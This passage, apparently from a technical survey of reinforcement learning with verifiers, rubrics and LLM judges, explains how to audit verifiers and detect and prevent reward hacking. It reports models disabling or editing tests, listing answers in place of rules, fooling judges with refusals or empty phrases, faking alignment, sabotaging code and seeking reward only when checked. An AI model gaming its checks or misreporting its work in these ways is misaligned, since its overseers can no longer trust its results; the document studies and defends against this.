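4. Report both rates as well as J, with a margin of error. With 200 right and 200 wrong responses drawn at random, a J of 0.70 has a 95% margin of about 0.07 either way.
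5. Read the false positives and look for shared features. For each feature, measure how often the policy produces it and whether the responses that contain it tend to be right.
6. If the reward gives partial credit, measure selection error on pairs of known quality and check whether the verifier is optimistic. Then run a short pilot and count the groups in which every rollout earns the same reward.
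7. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on fresh rollouts throughout training.

The last step matters because error rates depend on the responses as well as on the verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a model-based verifier with no answer key caught 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected 49.0% of right responses on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest. The same verifier can therefore become less accurate as the policy improves and moves on to harder problems. Accuracy can also fall quickly. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded near misses, the false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50 of a 500-step run, so an audit halfway through would have come too late.

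## Catching reward hacking during training

Even a developer who has audited the verifier needs to check for reward hacking during training. Hacking raises the reward curve just as real learning does, so the two can look identical until someone measures performance on the intended task.

### Rising reward, falling correctness

Moya and colleagues divide the responses a verifier accepts into correct ones and hacks, their word for wrong responses that pass. Suppose a verifier accepts 50% of a policy's responses, and 10% of those are hacks. Then 45% of all responses are correct and 5% are hacks. Suppose that later in training the verifier accepts 70%, and half of those are hacks. The average reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.7, but the share of correct responses has fallen from 45% to 35%.

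A growing share of hacks doesn't always have this effect, because rising acceptance can make up for it. If p is the acceptance rate and q is the hacked share of accepted responses, then p(1 − q) of all responses are correct. This quantity falls when

$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots stand for rates of change. At the start of the example, each extra point of acceptance adds 0.9 points of correct responses, and each extra point of hacked share removes 0.5. The policy therefore gets worse if the hacked share rises more than 1.8 times as fast as acceptance. By the end, a ratio of about 0.7 is enough.

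Moya and colleagues identify two effects that change the hacked share. The first, hack bias, arises because correct responses and hacks earn the same reward. Each kind influences the update in proportion to how common it is, so a policy that hacks more gets a stronger push towards hacking. The second, leakage, occurs when learning from correct responses also makes hacks more likely. For example, if rejected responses tend to be long, correct ones shorter, and hacks shortest of all, a policy that learns from its correct responses to write less will drift towards hacks. Leakage can also work in the other direction, and if it is strong enough it outweighs the bias.

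The initial share of hacks among accepted responses also matters. In simulations simple enough to compute every probability exactly, correctness rose throughout when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the beginning when it was 50%. The reward rose in all three cases.

### What the training log cannot show

The previous section mentioned a proof that training logs cannot be used to tell whether accepted responses are wrong. The proof compares two imaginary runs with the same model, problems, verifier and random numbers, where every accepted response is correct in the first run but some are hacks in the second. Training depends only on the verifier's verdicts, so both runs produce the same responses, rewards and gradients. A monitor that uses only this record must give the same answer for both runs, so it either raises a false alarm in the first or misses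 the hacks in the second.

By the same reasoning, even a developer who knows that hacks exist cannot reliably tell from the record which accepted responses are hacks. It also follows that no adjustment based on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without risking correct responses too. These adjustments include the KL penalty and similar restraints, which depend only on the policy and the verifier. They may slow hacking in a particular run, but they cannot target it specifically.

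The proof assumes a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response, though allowing such rejections would not help the monitor. More importantly, it assumes the monitor knows nothing about the task beyond the verifier's verdicts. In practice, monitors often know more. For example, a reviewer who knows what a program is supposed to do can recognise a hack when the program returns the expected outputs without computing them. The theorem therefore rules out guarantees based on reward curves and gradients alone, but it does not rule out detection by monitors that understand the task.

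Such a monitor can also read the policy's reasoning, which may describe a hack openly, but this evidence may weaken as training goes on. Reasoning models tend to drift into unusual or seemingly nonsensical language. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) proves that RLVR places no limit on this drift, whereas supervised training does, and that a developer cannot limit it without also limiting the expected reward. In his experiments, the drift appeared when RLVR taught reasoning that developers could not draw out of the base model. Reasoning may therefore become hardest to read on new kinds of task, where reviewers also have the least experience of what a hack looks like.

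### Correcting the update with audits

An audit, in the sense Moya and colleagues use, establishes whether an accepted response is really correct. Their method uses audits to change the training update itself:

1. After the verifier has scored a batch, the system picks some of the accepted responses at random and obtains their true labels.
2. From the audited hacks, it estimates which change in the model's parameters would make hacks more likely. If it audits a quarter of accepted responses, it counts each hack four times to make up for those it did not check.
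3. It removes any part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate.
4. It subtracts what remains from the ordinary GRPO update.

The third step protects correct responses. Every accepted response is either correct or a hack, so if the acceptance rate stays the same while hacks decline, correct responses must increase.

To test the method, Moya and colleagues gave a model with 0.5 billion parameters a digit puzzle. Each prompt gives replacements for the digits 1 and 2, such as 21 for 1 and 12 for 2, which the model must apply to a six-digit string. With these replacements, 122112 becomes 211212212112. The verifier checks only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt also contains a hint with the correct last two digits but at least one error in the other ten, so copying it earns the reward. The model first learned from examples of correct, hacked and rejected answers,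 and then trained for 20 rounds. The table gives averages over five runs on new puzzles.

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with all four steps | All | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with all four steps | A quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| GRPO without step 3 | All | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
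| GRPO without step 3 | A quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

A developer who saw only the acceptance rates would have judged all five trained versions equally good. The audits accounted for nearly all the difference in results, and auditing only a quarter of accepted responses, about 72 per run, was enough. The third step sped up learning but did not change the final result. With full audits, 85.0% of responses were correct after five rounds with that step, compared with 65.6% without it.

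The test favoured audits because a program could label every response exactly, the only obvious hack was in the prompt, and any accepted response could be selected for audit. Mistaken labels or blind spots would weaken the correction. In the simulations, hacks remained common when audits covered only a small fixed set of responses. No one has shown that the method works on a large model whose hacks are hard for people to recognise.

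Random audits are also useful to a developer who only wants a warning of reward hacking, without changing the training algorithm. If 5% of accepted responses are hacks, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If 1% are hacks, the sample has to be about 300 for the same chance. A developer could check that many at regular intervals in most runs, at least where a person can judge a response in a few minutes.

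### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

Reward hacking also appears in models that companies have released. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested models on logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and states whether each train goes east or west. The model has to write a general rule, for example that a train goes east if it has a red car. The standard verifier applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks that it gives the correct direction for each one. A response that merely lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, although it contains no rule.

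Helff and colleagues detect this with a second check. They make a copy of the puzzle, changing only the names of all the trains and cars. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list of the old names fails. The check needs only the model's final answer, so it also works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden. The table shows results on the 250 hardest of 1,000 puzzles.

| Model | Solved with a real rule | Passed only the original check |
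|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 73.6% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2% | 2.8% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0% |

With the original check alone, GPT-5 Nano would have scored about 77% and ranked well above GPT-5. More reasoning effort helped GPT-5 Mini find real rules but also led to more shortcuts. Across all models, 458 of the 498 shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles.

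Helff and colleagues describe the shortcuts as specific to models trained with RLVR, because eight models without such training never used them. That comparison is suggestive at best, because OpenAI's training methods are partly presumed and the two OLMo 3 models, which had RLVR training, used no shortcuts either. OLMo 3.1 32B, which had the same training for longer, used 13 shortcuts across all the puzzles. RLVR alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to produce shortcuts, and the amount of it may matter.

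A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with the original check as its reward and the other with the stricter check, which uses renamed puzzles. In the first run, the scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept climbing while the stricter one levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. Only the stricter check, which played no part in the first run's reward, revealed the problem, and it did so about halfway through that run.

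Some shortcuts were harder to spot by eye. GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list as a rule, with a long series of alternatives that each named a particular car. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal their exploits. But the prompt asked for a rule, so a model could write its list this way just by following the prompt.

### When the policy can edit the tests

The train puzzles left the verifier intact. In many coding environments, the policy can also change the files that the verifier depends on. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment for studying this tampering. The model receives one file with the numbers and target of a Countdown puzzle, and another with the test. It can solve the puzzle or alter either file so that the test passes. The training reward depends on the test, while a hidden program checks the answer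 against the original puzzle. A rollout counts as a hack if it passes the test without solving the original puzzle.

When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with GRPO, two learned to hack and the other six got better at the puzzles. They then gave those six preliminary training on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of the solutions were hacks, because o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. After this preparation, two of the six models hacked in 80% to 90% of rollouts at the peak of training. Two others hacked in less than 20%, and one, Llama-3.1-8B, hardly ever hacked.

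The preparation also influenced how the models hacked. A 7-billion-parameter model that had seen the contaminated solutions hacked on 96.3% of problems when it always chose its most probable output, almost always by disabling the test. A 3-billion-parameter model that had discovered hacking by itself hacked on 60.7%, always by changing the puzzle's target. The contaminated solutions seem to have taught the first model a particular method as well as a general tendency to hack.

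Resistance to hacking depended on the share of hacks in the preliminary set. In a further experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the set at 2,000 solutions and varied that share. Llama-3.2-3B, which had mostly resisted at 1.2%, reached a hacking rate of about 80% at shares of 5%, 10% and 20%, though it took longer at lower shares. A small Qwen model's rate levelled off at about 19% when the share was 5%, and near 50% at the higher shares.

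This is a warning about distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Developers usually filter such data by keeping the solutions that pass the tests, as Khalifa and colleagues did, but this also keeps the hacks, which pass the tests by definition. Checking a random 250 of the solutions against the original puzzles would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one hack.

Hacking can also seem to disappear and then return. Gupta and Joshi summarise an experiment by Wu and Tang in which the policy could overwrite its evaluator. Hacking attempts failed and became less common at first, but later ones succeeded. One model, Phi-4-mini, finished with a hack rate of 99.9% and solved only 1.2% of problems on a single attempt. A developer who saw the early decline might have concluded that training had removed the behaviour. The right response to a few failed attempts is to close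 the route they targeted.

### What each remedy has been tested on

If a verifier's verdicts alone cannot separate hacks from correct answers, a remedy must use other information or block the exploit outright. The remedies differ in where they get that information, and most have been tested on only one kind of hack.

Structural checks, such as renaming the trains, rely on the developer's knowledge of which changes to a problem should leave a good answer valid. They take little compute, and in Helff and colleagues' experiment the check removed the hacking gap completely. But the experiment covered only one family of puzzles, and the check catches only answers that depend on the names. Other tasks would need different changes, such as running a program on fresh inputs or reordering multiple-choice options, and there is no obvious equivalent for essays.

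Developers need barriers to prevent tampering. Self-play SWE-RL, described earlier, restores the original test files before it scores a repair, which would undo the edits in Countdown-Code. Barriers stop only the exploits a developer has anticipated, and models vary greatly in how often they find others. Gupta and Joshi report that 13 frontier models exploited the scripts that graded their use of software tools at rates between 0% and 22.3%.

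*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes finding such faults before training by fuzzing the verifier, a software-testing technique that here means feeding it large numbers of unusual responses. Any wrong response the verifier accepts points to a fault that the developer can repair. The method covers verifiers for structured calls to software tools, as well as code verifiers that run only the visible tests or accept printed output as evidence that a program is correct. Audits during training are still useful because a policy may find a fault that the fuzzer missed.

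Demonstrations of good behaviour can provide information that no one has written down as a rule. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines the verifier's reward with a second reward learned from demonstrations, and tests this on Countdown-Code. Training on the verifier's reward alone soon led to hacking. With the second reward added, the model hacked very little and was nearly as accurate as one trained on the true reward, even though 10% of the demonstrations were hacks.

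Khalifa and colleagues, by contrast, found that 1.2% was enough to seed hacking. The results probably differ because the two studies used the examples differently. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, the model imitated them once, and afterwards nothing in the reward favoured the honest majority. In the later work, the demonstrations kept shaping the reward throughout training, so the honest 90% continued to discourage the exploit. The later paper warns that the method will not always prevent hacking and that it depends on demonstrations that contain the desired behaviour.

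Signals from inside the model could also help catch reward hacking. Moya and colleagues describe Grift, which groups responses by the gradients they produce. A person or program inspects a few examples from each group, labels the whole group, and uses the labels to filter later training data. A related method measures how much reasoning a model needs before its answer passes the verifier, on the assumption that a hack takes less work than a solution. Gradients and reasoning are part of the training record, so the impossibility result applies to them as well. They are useful only when combined with outside knowledge, such as the inspected examples or the assumption that hacking is easier. That assumption can fail, since GPT-5 Mini took shortcuts more often when it had more room to reason.

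A developer who can take only one precaution should probably keep a stricter check out of the reward and compare its score with the reward throughout the run. Where no stricter check exists, random audits can take its place. Adding the stricter check to the reward, as Helff and colleagues did in their second run, removes the known exploit, but the check is then no longer an independent measure and the developer needs a new one.

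### What hacking does to the rest of the model

A reward hack that stays within its training environment wastes compute and damages one skill, but hacking is more concerning when it spreads to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues report that hacking learned on Countdown puzzles carried over to HumanEval, which the models had not trained on.

The best-known evidence of a wider effect comes from Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers gave a model information about ways to hack its rewards and trained it in coding environments Anthropic used for its own models. The model learned to hack, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and attempting to sabotage code.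 Ordinary safety training on conversations fixed its behaviour in conversations, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent.

Preventing the hacking avoided these effects, and more varied safety training reduced them. With inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. This suggests that the harm came more from learning the hack as something forbidden than from the hack itself. Because the researchers told the model about the hacks in advance, the study is better evidence of what hacking can cause than of how often it causes these effects in ordinary training.

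A model may also come to seek reward in general. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will score well and acts accordingly, whether or not the result is what its designers intended. In a well-known older example, a program trained on a boat-racing game hacked its reward by steering in circles to collect points, though it had no concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it. For example, it might consider faking a test result, conclude that a grader would probably catch it, and solve the problem honestly. None of the checks described so far would detect this, and the model could stop behaving well as soon as it concluded that no one was checking.

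Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this tendency in July 2026. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Using synthetic documents, they taught each version that its grader favoured one behaviour and that another authority, such as its users or developers, favoured a different one. They then observed which preference the model followed. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often, which suggests that training strengthened an inclination to satisfy whatever assigns the reward.

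*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to OLMo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. The reason for the difference is unclear, since the replication was a project for a training course and OLMo 3 and o3 differ in many ways. The null result fits Helff and colleagues' finding that OLMo 3 used no shortcuts on the train puzzles. The amount or kind of reinforcement learning may matter, but two models are too few to establish that.

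Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers one theoretical account of when reward-seeking should appear. It sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Suppose a run has 10,000 updates, split equally among its environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced in 1,000 updates if there are 10 environments, but in only 10 updates if there are 1,000. Reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader rewards, can be reinforced in every update in both cases.

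*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the environments are varied enough. The boundary between runs where it dominates and runs where it doesn't is close to a straight line when its initial frequency and the variety of environments are both plotted on logarithmic scales. A developer who made reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start could therefore lose that advantage by increasing variety by some fixed factor. Real models may not follow such a simple rule. If they do, increasing variety makes narrow tricks less rewarding but general attention to the grader more rewarding.

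## Rewarding open-ended work with judges and rubrics

A verifier checks a response against something definite, such as a test suite, a formal statement or a reference answer. Essays, advice, research plans and designs seldom come with any of these, because many different answers can be good. It can take years to learn whether advice was good, and only a specialist may notice the flaw in a research plan, so reliable labels are slow and expensive to collect. A critic can usually say what is wrong with a particular design, but no one can list in advance everything that might be wrong with the next one. Unless a developer can recast such work as something checkable, the reward has to come from a judge, a language model that reads the response and scores it, often using a written list of criteria called a rubric.

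### One answer, two kinds of error

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The formula in the reference answer gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but the answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first because correcting too fast is risky.

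Suppose a response quotes the patient's values accurately, notes that the acidosis is severe, calculates the 780 mEq, and then advises giving that amount "carefully" over four hours. The table shows its scores on six of the rubric's seven criteria, using the weights from the study's experiments.

| Criterion | Weight | Accurate judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Met | Met |
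| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | Not met | Not met |
| Explains why the first correction should be partial | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | Met | Met |
| Mentions the risks of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **0.43** | **0.78** |

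The lenient judge counted the word "carefully" as both an explanation and a warning, a mistake a better judge would avoid. But even the accurate judge gives 0.43 to a response that recommends five times the reference dose, because points for easy criteria make up for missing the most important one. The rubric also has no criterion for finding the cause of the acidosis, so a response that ignored the cause could receive the full reward. Fixing these specification errors requires changing the rubric or how its points are combined.

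*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) changes how points are added up by grouping criteria that must all hold. A response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. If the formula and the dose formed such a group, the accurate judge's reward would fall from 0.43 to 0.22.

### From criteria to a reward

The calculation in the table is a weighted average:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

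Here c is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w is the criterion's weight. An ordinary answer check is the special case with a single criterion. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a looser version, in which the judge sees the whole rubric and gives one overall score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, but its scores are harder to explain. Both versions give partial credit, so GRPO can learn from a group in which no response is fully right.

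Each question needs its own rubric. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse because it missed what each question required. Gunjal and colleagues therefore had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per question, usually from a reference answer. In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 clinical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others:

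| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer helped the judge about as much as a rubric did, and the best result came from using the reference to write the rubric. A rubric written without a reference contains only what its writer already knows, much as a proposer without documents can ask only about what the model remembers. Using a stronger model to write the rubrics made up part of the difference. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without references led to a score of 34.2%.

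The study's HealthBench results are weaker evidence because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the main evaluation. A policy that had learned to write answers this model overrates would have scored well on both. The results on GPQA-Diamond are more reliable because its questions are multiple-choice. On that benchmark, the best rubric method beat direct judge scoring by up to 7% in relative terms.

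Later work has combined rubrics with exact checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a system that used exact rewards for closed questions and rubrics for open ones, and performed better with both than with either alone. The survey also describes rubrics that penalize spurious steps in mathematical solutions whose final answers are correct.

### When the judge gives credit too easily

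In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's mistakes from the rubric's. They used the same rubrics to train the same 7-billion-parameter model against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. For evaluation only, a panel of three frontier models from different companies applied those rubrics to the same responses.

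Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria. In 10.3% of its verdicts it credited a criterion the panel rejected, and in 6.8% it rejected one the panel credited. On science questions it agreed with the panel on only 75.8% of criteria, and it wrongly credited a criterion in 19.8% of its verdicts. The strong judge agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria in both subjects.

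Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied and counted those that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the share of these new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way. The percentages cover only new credits, not everything the judge credited.

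The medical policy trained with the weak judge also did worse on HealthBench, an outside test. Its score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of the gain, while the training reward kept rising.

The judge's mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. It gave credit for a multi-part criterion when the response met only some parts, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related claim in place of the required one. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Developers can therefore help any judge by splitting compound criteria and asking for exact statements, though narrower criteria may also reject good answers that take another approach.

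A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is only a rough guide to its effect in training. When medical experts labelled responses, the weak judge's agreement with them scored 76.3 and the strong judge's scored 80.2, a small gap given how much their training runs differed. Gupta and Joshi cite one experiment in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while those at 92% or more improved it. On the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, 18 judges ranged from 55.65% to 84.81% in balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. According to the survey, nine frontier judges carried only about as much information as two independent ones because they tended to make the same mistakes.

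The panel takes too many resources to run throughout most training runs, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning that needs fewer. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sample responses, and compare how likely the policy is to write those responses with and without the rubric. The two likelihoods converge as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. Under the weak judge, this convergence stalled or reversed within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward gave no reason to stop.

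In the same test, the untrained model already scored 0.75 with the panel when its prompt included the medical rubric, compared with 0.25 without it. Training against the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. Much of what the policy had to learn was therefore how to guess the grading criteria.

### When the judge is right and the answer is worse

Even with the strong judge, the medical run produced answers that did better against the rubric but worse when judged without it. A panel of three frontier models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when judging without it. The trained model's answers had nearly tripled in length. On a scale from 1 to 7, the panel rated them 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and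 2.91 lower for conciseness.

The likely cause is that the rubrics reward what a response contains much more than what it avoids. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and only 8.6% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should mention, but an answer can mislead, ramble or overstate in far more ways than anyone could write down. Gunjal and colleagues did include criteria for avoiding common mistakes in their model-written rubrics, but dropping them left the HealthBench score at 37.2%, perhaps because the criteria were too vague to catch real mistakes.

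No doctor compared the two sets of answers, so the 78.4% is not a medical judgment. Some of the preference may also reflect the instructions for judging without the rubric, which asked for separate ratings of conciseness and relevance and said that a long answer with several errors should score below a short, accurate one. The effect was smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues connect this with HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, but the policy was not trained on those rubrics, so a difference in the questions seems a more likely reason.

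Two later methods work on the rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair their defects before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random subset of the criteria at each step, so the policy isn't always optimising the same list. Every 20 steps, it also has a stronger judge from another model family regrade the policy's responses, and it tracks how many criteria only the training judge marks as met. Dropout makes it harder to tailor answers to particular criteria, but it can't add criteria missing from the rubric. A rubric that is merely incomplete may still be worth using. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which reversing the criteria cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some out did much less harm.

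### Outputs that fool the judge

Some policies stop attempting the task. In one case from the survey by Gupta and Joshi, a judge tended to approve responses that began like a piece of reasoning, and by the end of training 94% of the policy's outputs were the same empty phrase. In another, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into blank responses that the judge accepted. Further training taught that judge to reject the known triggers and prevented such collapses, but another search found new triggers that fooled judges trained this way 8.75% to 31% of the time.

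In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge to study how policies find such weaknesses. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two. Biases less related to the task took longer to find. A short pilot run could therefore miss a weakness that a policy would exploit in a full run.

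In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before it scores is harder to fool. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, and then trained policies against those judges. Training against any of the judges that scored without reasoning led to severe reward hacking. Larger judges of this kind, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed it.

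Policies trained against reasoning judges also earned high scores from GPT-OSS-120B. However, all 100 examples that the researchers inspected from one policy were refusals to do the task, with added text that presented the refusal as correct. GPT-OSS-120B kept approving such outputs even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this tactic. The policy, which had only 8 billion parameters, also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1. This score was just above DeepSeek-R1's.

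Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed test set did not predict which judges would fail. A judge with a rubric but no reasoning scored 89.7, where 100 is perfect agreement, and a reasoning judge scored 89.3. Yet GPT-OSS-120B gave low scores to policies trained against the non-reasoning judge and high scores to those trained against the reasoning judge. Using a separate, stronger judge for evaluation did not protect the researchers, because the exploit worked on that judge too. The reasoning judges had been trained on GPT-OSS-120B's own reasoning, and when Liu and colleagues left out that training, the policies fooled only the judges they were trained against. Developers should therefore avoid evaluating a policy with the model that taught its judge, and should have people read samples of the outputs whichever judge they use.

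Another defence is to leave less for the judge to decide. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants in a simulated smartphone, where a task might involve booking a cab or messaging colleagues. Its verifier uses exact rules for fixed details such as identifiers, and also checks the order and timing of actions. A judge assesses only flexible text, such as the wording of a message, with extra checks against hacking. On 450 attempts, the verifier agreed with human labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. A judge alone agreed 72% of the time, and nearly half of the attempts it accepted were wrong. The approach suits tasks in which most actions have a definite right form, unlike essays, where the rules would leave almost everything to the judge.

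### Why judges may still be good enough

The basic argument for judges is that comparing two pieces of work is easier than producing either. A reader who could not write a good legal brief may still notice that one of two briefs ignores the opposing side's main point. GRPO can train a model with little more than such comparisons.

The judge that trains the best policy also doesn't have to be the most accurate one. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which a judge with a checklist did worse than specialised reward models on a standard accuracy test but trained better policies. They don't explain the result, but a checklist ties the reward to specific requirements in the request, which may leave a policy less room to gain points through length or tone.

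Judges also improve with training. Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on GPT-OSS-120B's scores, which raised its agreement with that model from 41.7 to 87.8. Hacking followed, which is a reason to train judges on the outputs of current policies as well as on a fixed collection.

Judges can also inspect work with tools, as in *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Given a budget workbook, the evaluator can retrieve the cells and recompute the totals instead of checking for the right headings. After each round the system may revise the evaluator's instructions, but it adopts a new version only if a fixed reviewer finds the new version's report on the same work better supported. The model's weights never change. On 600 office tasks, this approach passed 37.0%, compared with 33.7% for the best competing method without outside feedback and 34.3% for a version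 that could not inspect the work with tools. A method that could see the benchmark's own scores reached 42.6%, so the evaluator achieved only part of the gain possible with those scores.

### Training a judge of written proofs

Mathematical proofs in ordinary language are a useful test for trained judges. Many proofs of a theorem may be valid, and there may be no final answer to compare, but experts largely agree on whether an argument holds. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write such proofs, a verifier to grade them, and a second verifier to check the first one's criticisms:

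1. They collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs and had a model attempt them. Experts graded a sample of the attempts as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for fundamentally flawed.
2. They trained the verifier to list a proof's faults and then grade it. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its grade and the expert's.
3. This reward had a loophole, because a verifier could give a bad proof the right grade while inventing the faults. Experts therefore rated a set of the verifier's reports, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier on those ratings. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the grade, and its score multiplies the verifier's reward.
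4. They trained the proof writer against the verifier. It had to write a proof and then grade its own work in the same format.
5. As the proofs improved, they became harder to grade. The system produced many independent reports on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check any faults they listed. If enough reports with the lowest grade survived this check, the proof received that grade. If no reported fault survived, it received a 1. The system discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.
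6. The newly graded proofs became training data for the next verifier. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human grading entirely.

The proof writer's reward in step 4, for a response in the required format, was

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,\left(1-|s'-s|\right)m$$

where s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the writer's own grade, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment. Take a proof that deserves 0. If the writer admits this and describes the faults accurately, it earns 0.24, and if it claims a 1, it earns nothing. For a proof that deserves 0.5, an accurate self-assessment earns 0.62, while claiming a 1 earns at most 0.50. The writer does best, of course, by finding the faults and repairing them before it answers.

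Step 5 relies on a version of the argument that judging is easier than producing. Finding a subtle error in a long proof is hard, but checking a particular line is much easier once a report has flagged it. More reports mean more chances of catching a real error, and the meta-verifier removes false alarms. The scheme is weakest against an error that every report misses, because the proof then receives a 1 and trains the next verifier to accept the same error. Shao and colleagues report that, in spot checks, the automatic grades agreed well with those of experts.

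Including the meta-verifier's scores in the training reward raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's grades less accurate. However, the meta-verifier also measured that quality, so some of the rise may come from reports that score higher without being better.

The final results are better grounded because human experts marked the proofs. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs and 64 reports on each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 in the 2024 undergraduate Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it solved fully had passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

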